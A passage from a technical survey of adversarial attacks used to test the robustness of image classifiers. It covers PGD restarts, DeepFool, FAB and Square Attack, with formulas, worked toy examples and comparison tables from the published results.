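| Training method | Step 0.01, 40 steps, 1 start | Step 0.2, 200 steps, 1 start | Step 0.2, 200 steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
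| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the step size and number of steps that Mądry's group chose for MNIST. Forty steps of 0.01 move each pixel by at most 0.4, but the ball is 0.6 wide, so a run that starts near one side cannot reach the other. As a result, the attack understates the vulnerability of adversarially trained networks by a few points and misses nearly all of the vulnerability of the two methods that need little compute.

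Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima in networks trained with logit pairing or logit squeezing. They also recorded the final losses of 10,000 PGD runs on single images. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above log 10 = 2.30 guarantees a misclassification, but on some images only a small share of the runs exceeded this value. Mądry's group had found that the final losses were tightly clustered on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This clustering evidently depends on the network, so one cannot assume it for a new defence.

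The results for adversarial logit pairing are less clear. On MNIST it stayed slightly ahead of adversarial training under the strongest attack, but Mosbach and his co-authors left open whether this lead reflects real robustness or a loss surface that is even harder to search. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they cut the accuracy of a model released by Kannan's group from 31.8% to 3.6%. They also cite an earlier test in which Engstrom and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a model trained on the full ImageNet to 0.6%.

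Mosbach and his co-authors recommend an exhaustive search over step sizes and numbers of steps, followed by many restarts. The strongest setting in the table takes up to two million gradients per image, 50,000 times as many as the default, and the best step size for one network may be poor for another. Few people who propose a defence will test it that thoroughly. Croce and Hein later addressed both weaknesses by changing the attack itself. Their version adapts the step size during the run and uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

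## FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein built for the minimum-norm problem, estimates the distance to the decision boundary and uses the estimate to set the length of each step. Unlike PGD, it therefore doesn't need a step size. Multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change the estimate, so FAB also doesn't need logits on a suitable scale, as PGD does when it uses cross-entropy. FAB builds on DeepFool, an older attack that reaches the boundary quickly but often far from the point nearest the original image.

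### DeepFool's jumps to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the distance formula for linear classifiers into an algorithm. Write m_l(x) = z_l(x) − z_y(x) for the margin of a wrong class l over the correct class y. At the current point x_k, the attack replaces each margin by its linear approximation and sets it to zero:

m_l(x_k) + ∇m_l(x_k)·(x' − x_k) = 0

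The points x' that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, an estimate of the boundary between l and y. Its distance from x_k is |m_l(x_k)| / ‖∇m_l(x_k)‖_q. DeepFool computes this distance for every wrong class and moves to the nearest hyperplane by the shortest route. Because the network is not linear, the predicted label may still be correct there. If so, the attack repeats the procedure from the new point, and it stops when the label first changes. Since the iterates can settle exactly on the boundary, the attack finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

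Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On one CIFAR-10 network, the L_2 norm of its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the norm of the image, against 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS more than 50. They also warned that a crude attack can give a misleading measure of robustness. When they fine-tuned a network on FGSM examples, measuring its robustness with FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

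The same warning applies to DeepFool, whose perturbations were five times as large as Carlini and Wagner's on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method is greedy and need not find the minimum. Each step is the shortest one from the current point to the estimated boundary, regardless of the distance from the clean image. For example, with two inputs and the L_2 norm, suppose the first step changes the first input by 0.06. At the new point, the estimated boundary is the line on which the second input has changed by 0.08. DeepFool goes straight to that line and stops at (0.06, 0.08), a distance of 0.1 from the clean image. The point on the line nearest the clean image is (0, 0.08), at a distance of 0.08, but DeepFool has no way to undo the useless first step.

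DeepFool also ignores the box when it projects, and clips afterwards. On the toy classifier in L_1, its first step raises the third input from 0.9 to 1.05, which is the smallest change that reaches class 2 if the box is ignored. Clipping lowers the input to 1, where the label is still correct. The next step raises the third input again and clipping undoes the change, so the attack makes no further progress.

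### Searching the linear regions of a network

Before FAB, Croce and Hein tried to avoid the linear approximation in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018). A hidden unit of a ReLU network outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the logits are exactly linear in the image, up to a constant. The input space therefore splits into regions, each bounded by one linear inequality per hidden unit. Finding the nearest misclassified point within a region is a convex problem, specifically a quadratic program for L_2 and a linear program for L_1 or L_∞.

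Solving this problem in every region would give the exact minimum, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the network. The attack instead starts from DeepFool's result, draws random points around the best adversarial examples found so far, and solves the problem in the regions that contain those points, at most 1,531 per image. On two small MNIST networks, the attack found the true minimum, as computed by an exact solver, for all 50 test images. DeepFool's perturbations were on average 12% and 14% too large, and Carlini and Wagner's 3% and 7%. For single images, the excess reached about 60% and 45%, respectively.

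In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) moved the solver to a graphics processor and handled networks with up to 2.8 million units. Part of the speedup came from solving the dual problem, which gives a lower bound on the distance within a region. The attack can leave a region once that bound exceeds the best distance found so far.

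The most striking result was for the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained against L_∞ attacks. At an L_2 radius of 2, its accuracy was 91.8% under DeepFool, 64.4% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 restarts. The linear-region attack reduced it to 3.2%. The network was only slightly less vulnerable in L_2 than an ordinary one, but someone who ran only the established attacks would have concluded that L_∞ training also gives good protection in L_2.

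In the main comparison, on nine models from three datasets, the linear-region attack was never more than 5 percentage points above the best result of any attack, while each rival was at least 50 points above the best result in its worst case. On CIFAR-10, however, Carlini and Wagner's attack was slightly better on average. The linear-region attack's main drawback was that it was slow. It took 150 hours to attack 500 CIFAR-10 images on one processor, while DeepFool took less than a minute.

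### One iteration of FAB

FAB returns to DeepFool's cheap linear approximation but keeps the clean image x in every step. It starts at x_0 = x and, at each iterate x_k, first selects the class with the nearest estimated boundary:

s = the wrong class l that minimises |m_l(x_k)| / ‖∇m_l(x_k)‖_q

It then projects two points onto the hyperplane of class s, the current iterate and the clean image. Write P for this projection, and

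u = P(x_k) − x_k, v = P(x) − x

P finds the nearest point that lies both on the hyperplane and in the box, so the result needs no clipping. The calculation takes O(d log d) operations, about as many as sorting d numbers. In L_1, one sorts the inputs by the absolute size of their gradient entries, moves the first as far as the box allows, and continues down the list until the point reaches the hyperplane. On the toy classifier, this raises the third input by 0.1 and the first by 0.067, a move DeepFool could not find. If the hyperplane does not intersect the box, P returns the corner of the box closest to the hyperplane, leaving unchanged any input with a zero gradient.

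The next iterate is a weighted average of the two projections:

x_(k+1) = Clip[(1 − α)(x_k + ηu) + α(x + ηv)]

α = min( ‖u‖_p / (‖u‖_p + ‖v‖_p), α_max )

With α = 0 and η = 1, this is DeepFool's step with an exact projection. A larger α pulls the iterate towards the point of the hyperplane nearest to the clean image. But the hyperplane approximates the boundary well only near x_k, and the clean image may be far away. So α shrinks as x_k approaches the boundary, and never exceeds α_max, which Croce and Hein set to 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The factor η extends both moves past the hyperplane, by 5% on these datasets, to make a label change more likely. Clipping at this stage only corrects for this extension.

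### From the first adversarial example to a closer one

When x_(k+1) has a wrong label, FAB saves it if it is the closest so far, then moves back a tenth of the way to the clean image:

x_(k+1) ← (1 − β)x + βx_(k+1), with β = 0.9

The next iteration starts from there and usually meets the boundary at a point a little closer to x. In the example with two inputs, leaving out the extension and counting ties as errors, FAB first moves to (0.054, 0.08). If the estimated boundary stays where it is, each later round multiplies the useless change in the first input by 0.82, and after ten rounds the distance is 0.0803, close to the minimum of 0.08. The backward step alone, with α = 0, would shrink that change more slowly, reaching a distance of 0.083.

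After the last iteration, FAB searches the segment between the clean image and the best adversarial example, x_out. The margin of class s is negative at one end and positive at the other, so linear interpolation estimates where it crosses zero:

x_new = x_out − (x_out − x)·m_s(x_out) / (m_s(x_out) − m_s(x))

The paper prints a plus sign in the denominator, which must be a mistake, because interpolating between a negative and a positive value requires their difference. The attack evaluates the network at x_new, substitutes x_new for the end of the segment with the same sign, and interpolates again, three times in all. It can then restart from a random point whose distance from the clean image is half the norm of the best perturbation or half a preset radius, whichever is smaller.

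On the toy classifier in L_∞, FAB selects class 3, the nearest wrong class, instead of the runner-up, and one projection reaches the boundary at δ = (0.067, 0.067, −0.067). Extending the move by 5% gives (0.07, 0.07, −0.07), the misclassified corner that PGD missed when it started from the clean input. The backward step shrinks each change to 0.063, which makes the label correct again. The second iteration crosses the boundary at 0.0670, and the final search returns 0.0667, the exact minimum.

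### Why the scale of the logits has no effect

Replacing every logit z_i with c·z_i + b, where c > 0, does not change FAB's iterates if the starting point is the same. The constant b cancels in every margin, and each margin and its gradient are multiplied by c. Both sides of the hyperplane's equation are therefore multiplied by c, which leaves the hyperplane unchanged. The factor c also cancels in the distance |m_l| / ‖∇m_l‖_q, so FAB selects the same class. The projections, α and the backward step depend only on points and distances, and the label depends only on the signs of the margins, so these do not change either. The factor c cancels in the final search too.

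Multiplying the toy logits by 1,000 stopped PGD at the clean input. For FAB, the gap to class 3 becomes 1,000 and the gradient becomes (5,000, 5,000, −5,000), so the distance is still 1/15.

Croce and Hein tested the property on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had published with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4% at ε = 8/255. PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 90.2%. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced it to 12.9% with a step size of ε/10 and 2.5% with a step size of ε/2. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the original network without any adjustment.

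They conclude that FAB is resistant to gradient masking. That is true for this cause of masking, but not in general. FAB still needs the gradients of the logits to point towards the boundary, so shattered gradients can make it fail too.

### How FAB compared with its rivals

Croce and Hein used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. On each dataset they attacked three networks, one trained normally, one trained against L_∞ attacks and one trained against L_2 attacks, at five radii per norm. Besides the attacks already described, they ran the Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA), a relative of PGD, in L_∞. In L_1 they ran SparseFool, which adapts DeepFool to sparse changes, and the elastic-net attack (EAD). The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and all radii, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

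| Norm | DeepFool or SparseFool | PGD, 100 restarts | Strongest other rival | FAB, 10 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ | 58.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% (DAA) | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| L_2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 37.0% (linear regions) | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| L_1 | 64.5% | 49.5% | 35.8% (EAD) | 33.3% | 29.5% |

Much of FAB's lead in L_2 and L_1 comes from the MNIST network on which the established attacks had already done poorly. At an L_2 radius of 2, FAB lowered this network's accuracy to 0.2% with 100 restarts, compared with 3.2% for the linear-region attack, though a single run of FAB left 15.6%. Without this network, the average accuracy under FAB is 39.6% in L_2, against 40.3% for the linear-region attack and 40.9% for Carlini and Wagner's. In L_1 it is 32.1%, against 32.6% for EAD. FAB's main advantage on the remaining networks is that a single method matches or slightly beats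 the specialized attacks in each norm.

FAB also had its worst result on the same MNIST network. In L_∞ at ε = 0.325, slightly above the radius used in training, FAB with 100 restarts left the network with 81.3% accuracy, while PGD left it with 64.7% and DAA with 64.2%. Croce and Hein do not explain this failure. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD beat FAB by about one point in L_∞ and one and a half in L_2, but FAB beat PGD by about two and a half points in L_1.

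PGD benefited from a step size chosen by a grid search over the same kinds of models, but it used only the cross-entropy loss. At 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 network trained against L_∞ attacks, a single run of FAB reduced accuracy to 23.8%, while 100 runs of PGD reduced it to 29.6%. A better loss might have closed part of this gap, but in their later evaluation of more than 50 defended classifiers, Croce and Hein report that FAB beat PGD in most cases outside MNIST even when PGD used other losses.

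Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, while each PGD iteration takes one of each. Croce and Hein therefore gave PGD 150 iterations and FAB 100. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in L_∞ or L_2, PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds to cover all five radii. FAB took 12,093 seconds with 100 restarts and 1,209 with 10, and Carlini and Wagner's attack took 3,691. For a single radius, PGD took about 6,400 seconds, roughly half as long as FAB with 100 restarts.

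Croce and Hein also added their changes to DeepFool one at a time, on the MNIST network trained against L_∞ attacks. Averaging the two projections lowered the measured robust accuracy even without the backward step. With the backward step, α_max = 0.1 did better than α_max = 0 at the same number of restarts, and restarts helped further. At ε = 0.35, accuracy was 89.8% under DeepFool, 48.7% under one run of FAB and 23.8% under 100 runs. The test covers only one unusually difficult network. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average L_∞ perturbation fell from 0.008 to 0.006.

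### Many classes and random outputs

To find the nearest hyperplane, FAB needs the gradient of every logit, which together form a Jacobian matrix with K rows and d columns. For a CIFAR-10 network, this matrix has 30,720 entries per image. For an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes and inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 150 million, which take up about 600 megabytes in single precision.

The targeted version of FAB fixes one class t for the whole run and projects onto the hyperplane between t and the correct class. It needs only the gradient of z_t − z_y, so the amount of computation per run no longer grows with K. The first run targets the wrong class with the highest score at the clean image, and each restart targets the class with the next-highest score. The target only guides the search, and any wrong label counts as a success.

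On the toy classifier in L_∞, the first run targets class 2, and only the second finds the shorter distance to class 3. The targeted version tries several classes instead of choosing the nearest, so it needs enough restarts to include the right one. Croce and Hein found that with the ten highest-scoring classes it was almost always stronger than the untargeted version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost always weaker on MNIST. They also chose it for their ensemble AutoAttack, with nine target classes and 100 iterations per run.

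Neither version suits a classifier that adds random noise to its input or weights. The noise changes the logits and moves the boundary slightly with each query, while FAB's backward step and final search place the adversarial example as close to the boundary as they can. On the toy classifier, the final point has a margin of almost zero. If the defence added symmetric noise to that margin, the label would be correct in about half of all queries. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.1 could continue to (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), where class 3 leads by 0.5 and small noise rarely restores the correct label. Noise also disturbs the search itself, since one misclassified query can make FAB save a point that the classifier usually labels correctly.

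## Square Attack, which searches at random without gradients

PGD and FAB can miss adversarial examples when a network's gradients do not point towards them. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced mainly to test robustness, uses no gradients. It recolours a random square of the image, checks the classifier's scores, and keeps the change only if it brings the image closer to a wrong label.

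### What scores alone can reveal

A score-based attacker can submit any image and see the score of every class, but doesn't know the network's weights and so cannot compute a gradient. Each submitted image is one query, and queries can be expensive. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, give the example of a commercial image filter for which a million queries would have cost about $2,400. In their experiments, a targeted attack on Inception v3 took a median of 11,550 queries when the attacker could see all the scores and 2.7 million when the attacker could see only the predicted label.

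Testers usually have the whole model, gradients included, but they still run score-based attacks because these can expose gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that an attack without gradients should almost always do worse than one with them, on individual images as well as on average. If it does better, that is strong evidence that the gradients are misleading. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes a model that passed this check, with 64.9% accuracy under a gradient-free attack but only 61.1% under PGD.

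### Estimating the gradient from queries

The first score-based attacks tried to recover the missing gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, changed one input value at a time by a small amount h in each direction and measured how the loss f responded:

g_i ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

Here e_i is the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The estimate is accurate but takes two queries per input value. Inception v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 input values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

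Chen and his colleagues therefore never computed a full gradient. They updated 128 randomly chosen values at a time, and on ImageNet they searched for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels, which they enlarged to the size of the image. Their limit of 1,500 iterations still allowed 384,000 queries per image. Within that limit, the attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of images, with perturbations about three times as large in L_2 norm as those from Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

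Ilyas and his co-authors estimated slopes along random directions instead of single input values. They drew n vectors u_1, ..., u_n from a normal distribution and computed

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ (f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i))·u_i

Each difference measures the slope along one direction, and the weighted sum tends to point along the gradient. The attack then took ordinary PGD steps with the sign of this estimate and needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimates. *Prior Convictions* (2018) improved success rates and query counts by a further factor of two to six by using prior knowledge about gradients, for example that they change little from one step to the next.

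*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used a similar estimate, SPSA, to test published defences. SPSA reduced the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence from 75% to below 10%, and the accuracy of an ImageNet defence from 75% to zero. The accuracy of the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group stayed close to its original 47%.

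Estimated gradients can fail in the same way as real ones. When the toy classifier's logits are multiplied by 1,000, the cross-entropy rounds to zero at the clean input and at every point very close to it, so the estimated gradient is zero too. Larger steps help, but Andriushchenko and his co-authors wanted an attack that did not follow a local slope.

### One iteration of the L_∞ attack

Square Attack is a form of random search, which Leonard Rastrigin described in 1963. Random search makes a random change and keeps it only if the objective improves. Square Attack uses the margin loss as its objective.

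1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the clean image. Within each stripe, every colour channel shifts by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. Choose a square of side h at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to the whole square.
4. Clip the result to the L_∞ ball and the box, and query the classifier.
5. Keep the new image if its margin is higher than the best so far. Stop if the label is wrong, and otherwise return to step 2.

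Because of the clipping, step 3 overwrites the existing perturbation in the square. Adding 2ε moves a value at −ε to +ε. It moves a value already at +ε outside the ball, and clipping returns it to +ε. Each channel of the square therefore ends up entirely at +ε or entirely at −ε, except where the box prevents it.

The side h follows from p, the fraction of pixels that the square covers. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. Andriushchenko and colleagues start at p = 0.05 on ImageNet, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. The later squares refine the coarse changes made by the early ones, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. The starting value of p is the only free parameter, and the attack is not sensitive to it. For every value they tried between 0.0125 and 0.4,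 the attack fooled a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on all test images with fewer than 140 queries on average.

The attack only checks which of two margins is larger, so multiplying all logits by 1,000 doesn't affect it. The attacker needs to see the logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover their differences. If the classifier reports only probabilities that have rounded to 0 and 1, every unsuccessful query returns the same output.

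On the toy classifier with ε = 0.07, PGD from the clean input stops at the corner (0.07, 0.07, 0.07), where the margin is −0.04. Suppose Square Attack starts from this corner and treats each of the three inputs as a square of side one. Flipping the sign of the first input lowers the margin to −0.46 and flipping the second lowers it to −0.18, so the attack rejects both changes. Flipping the third gives the corner (0.07, 0.07, −0.07), which is misclassified. Each query has a one-in-six chance of proposing this change, so the attack takes six queries on average.

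The cross-entropy gradient pointed away from that corner because the margin first gets worse along the way. It drops to about −0.31 near the middle, where class 2 has lost most of its gain and class 3 has not yet caught up. Square Attack jumps across this dip in one move. From the other starting corners, it also eventually reaches the misclassified corner, whichever improving flips it takes. Only 36% of PGD runs from random starts reached it.

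### Why corners, and why squares

Searching only the corners of the ball makes the problem much smaller and usually weakens the attack only slightly. For a linear loss, the best perturbation is a corner, which FGSM computes. Networks are close enough to linear near an image for most of the perturbation's values to follow this pattern, and Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful L_∞ perturbations usually have values of ±ε almost everywhere. Some earlier attacks also searched the corners but kept their squares on a fixed grid, whereas Square Attack can place a square anywhere in the image.

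The argument for squares comes from convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small square filters over the image and computes a weighted sum of each patch. A perturbation can change that sum most when it covers the whole patch, so an attacker who can change a fixed number of pixels should cover as many whole patches as possible. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the nearest shape to one, covers the most. With a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 block contains 16 whole patches, a 4 by 9 block contains 14, and a 2 by 18 block contains none. The proof concerns an upper bound on the first layer's response, so it doesn't guarantee that a square changes the final scores most.

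A separate reason to use one sign for the whole square is that gradients of image classifiers tend to be similar across neighbouring pixels. If the gradient has the same value v throughout a square of side h, a change with a single sign alters the loss by about 2εh²|v| in one channel. With an independent sign for each pixel, most contributions cancel and the typical change is about 2εh|v|, which is 50 times smaller for a square of side 50.

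Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05. Every variant fooled the network on every image, so the variants differed only in how many queries they needed.

| Changed region | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
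| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Scattered pixels | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |

Keeping the changed pixels together matters most. The stripes mainly help on easy images, where they more than halve the median number of queries. Horizontal stripes also work, averaging 83 queries.

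### Moving perturbation between windows in L_2

The L_∞ constraint limits each pixel separately, while the L_2 constraint sets one budget for the whole image, so an attack at the L_2 limit can change one region more only by changing another less. The L_2 version of Square Attack therefore picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in the second, and uses the freed budget in the first. The squared norms of non-overlapping windows add, so if the two windows hold perturbations of norm 0.3 and 0.4, the first ends up with norm √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and the total norm stays the same. The attack also uses in the first window any budget left over from earlier clipping to the valid pixel range.

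The new perturbation in the first window combines the old one with a fixed pattern. The pattern has two peaks of opposite sign and fades with distance from each, because L_2 perturbations tend to concentrate large changes in a few places. The search starts from a 5 by 5 grid of tiles, each filled with this pattern. Giving every pixel of the pattern a random sign raised the average number of queries on ResNet-50 from 616 to 1,050, while using a single peak raised it only to 650.

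### What the convergence theorem covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search converges under certain conditions. Let g be the function that the search lowers, here the margin with its sign reversed, and let M bound how fast its gradient can change. Over T iterations with step size s = γ/√T, the random update δ must average to zero and satisfy two conditions, for some positive constants A and B:

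E‖δ‖₂² ≤ A·s², and E|δ·v| ≥ B·s·‖v‖₂ for every direction v

The first keeps updates small. The second requires them to have some component along every direction, so that no gradient can stay hidden from the search. On average, one iteration then lowers g by at least ½·E|δ·∇g| − (M/2)·E‖δ‖₂², since the search keeps the helpful updates and discards the rest. Adding this up over all iterations gives

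min over t of E‖∇g(x_t)‖₂ ≤ (2 / (γB√T)) · (g(x_0) − E g(x_(T+1)) + γ²AM/2)

The right-hand side shrinks as T grows, so the search gets arbitrarily close to a point where the gradient is zero, but the classifier may still label that point correctly.

Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their L_∞ updates violate the second condition. Their counterexample uses a square of side 2 and a direction v that alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard. The update has one sign throughout the square, so its inner product with v is proportional to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 wherever the square lies. (The paper writes v as a power of −1 whose exponent is the product of the row and column numbers, but the exponent must be their sum for the four terms to cancel.) If the gradient had this pattern, no update of that size would make first-order progress.

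They show instead that the second condition holds when every pixel in the square gets its own random sign. For images of w by w pixels, E|δ·v| is then at least √2·ε·(h²/w²)·‖v‖₂. This variant needed 153 queries on average in the test above, about twice as many as the recommended attack. Even for this variant, the theorem leaves out the projection onto the ball and assumes a smooth network, which excludes ReLU units. It also requires updates to keep shrinking as T grows, but the smallest update the attack can propose is 2ε on one pixel. The theorem therefore supports random search in general more than it supports Square Attack.

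### Queries on ImageNet

The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Bandits is the attack from *Prior Convictions*, and SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the average and median number of queries over successful attacks.

| L_∞ attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
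| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter, its closest competitor. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. An evolutionary attack had a slightly lower median of 20 queries on Inception v3, but it failed on 2.3% of images.

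A radius of 0.05 is 12.75/255, which leaves visible marks. At 4/255, Square Attack still failed on only 0.3% of images with ResNet-50 and 5.4% with Inception v3, but the average number of queries rose to 652 and 1,013.

In L_2 at ε = 5, Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images with Inception v3 and under 1% with the other two networks. SimBA, which adds small changes in mutually orthogonal directions, failed on 35.5% with Inception v3 and on 12.7% and 7.9% with the other two. These changes cannot undo one another, so SimBA stops improving once it has used up its budget. SimBA sometimes had a lower average number of queries, but only because it failed on the hard images. On the images that all the compared attacks could fool, Square Attack needed about half as many queries.

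Targeted attacks are harder. The margin loss worked poorly for them on ImageNet, probably because the highest-scoring other class keeps changing and successive updates cancel. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore used the cross-entropy of the target class. With this loss, the L_∞ version reached every target on Inception v3 with a median of 2,859 queries, about a quarter of what Ilyas and colleagues had needed at the same radius. The L_2 version did worse than Bandits, missing 33.5% of its targets compared with 24.5%.

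### Where it finds more than white-box attacks

The most useful results for a tester are those for networks where PGD does badly. The table gives robust accuracy, with the number of PGD restarts in brackets. The first two rows are for the MNIST network that Mądry's group trained against L_∞ attacks. Earlier L_2 attacks had also given misleading results on this network.

| Network and radius | PGD, one run | PGD, restarts | Square Attack, one run |
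|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L_∞ training, L_2 = 2 | 79.6% | 59.8% (100) | 16.7% |
| MNIST, L_∞ training, L_2 = 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100) | 2.4% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing, L_∞ = 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000) | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing, L_∞ = 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000) | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing, L_∞ = 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100) | 7.2% |

Against clean logit pairing, Square Attack used at most 20,000 queries per image, while the strongest PGD setting used up to two million gradients. PGD with restarts was still slightly better, so Square Attack's advantage here is mainly that it needs less computation. A tester who compared Square Attack with a single PGD run would have seen a large discrepancy and known that something was wrong.

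Square Attack also did well on networks without obvious masking. With 50 restarts, it lowered the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network at L_∞ = 0.3 to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack. It lowered the accuracy of another robust MNIST network, trained with TRADES, to 92.58%, below the previous best of 93.33%. Croce and Hein later made it the only black-box attack in AutoAttack.

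Randomised defences are harder to judge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that they often defeat gradient-free attacks, but Square Attack succeeded against one that averages the network's output over random nearby points. On ImageNet, this defence's accuracy was 76.1% under PGD and 0.4% under Square Attack. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the attack stops at the first wrong label and another query on the same image might return the right one.

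Noise in the scores can also mislead the search. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) notes that random search and gradient estimation both depend on the difference between two outputs. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence against score-based attacks that multiplies the logits by a random positive factor. This never changes the label, but it can reverse a comparison. For example, a margin of −0.04 scaled by 2 becomes −0.08, which looks worse than a margin of −0.06 scaled by 1. White-box PGD on the margin loss still takes the same sign steps, so a defence of this kind can keep Square Attack from finding adversarial examples without removing any of them.

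### Vision transformers and newer attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested only convolutional networks on ImageNet, and both the stripes and the argument for squares depend on how those networks process images. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another, became common only after Square Attack appeared. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists varying performance across architectures among the attack's weaknesses.

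Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) provide a recent comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. Their attack, RIBA, trains a small network on the results of past queries to predict the loss of a new perturbation, then uses these predictions to improve the distribution from which it draws the next one. At ε = 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet images, the results were as follows:

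| Network | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception v3 | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack still works on the transformer. Its median query count is more than three times as high as on Inception v3, but its average is slightly lower, so the extra queries are on the easy images. Krone and colleagues conclude that the stripes suit transformers poorly, which fits the numbers, but they did not test other starting patterns. In *GreedyPixel* (2025), two attacks that change few pixels and set no limit on ε needed between three and four times as many queries on a vision transformer as on a VGG network. Part of the increase in Square Attack's median may therefore come from the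 transformer itself.

RIBA needs fewer queries than Square Attack on hard images. On the 5% of Inception v3 images that were hardest for each attack, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. On a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, both attacks fooled the classifier on every image, RIBA with an average of 107 queries and Square Attack with 147. These savings matter to an attacker who pays for each query, but less to a tester who has the model, because RIBA updates its own model 160 times between queries. Krone and colleagues also ran RIBA on a strongly robust CIFAR-10 network, where it fooled the classifier on 18 of 100 images, the same number as PGD, but they did not run Square Attack there.

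## Auto-PGD and the difference of logits ratio loss

Square Attack may beat PGD on a network because PGD had a bad step size or a bad loss, even if the network's gradients are useful. Croce and Hein changed both. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size during the run, so the tester only has to choose the number of iterations. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant.

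### What a fixed step size costs

Croce and Hein found three weaknesses in PGD: its step size is fixed, it does not account for the number of iterations available, and it does not adjust to whether the loss is still rising.

Suppose the loss is highest when one input value has changed by 0.05. With sign steps of 0.02 from the clean input, the change grows to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, then alternates between 0.04 and 0.06 for the rest of the run. A step of 0.001 would get much closer to the maximum, but it would need 50 iterations and could get stuck at a small local maximum. Even on convex problems, a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence.

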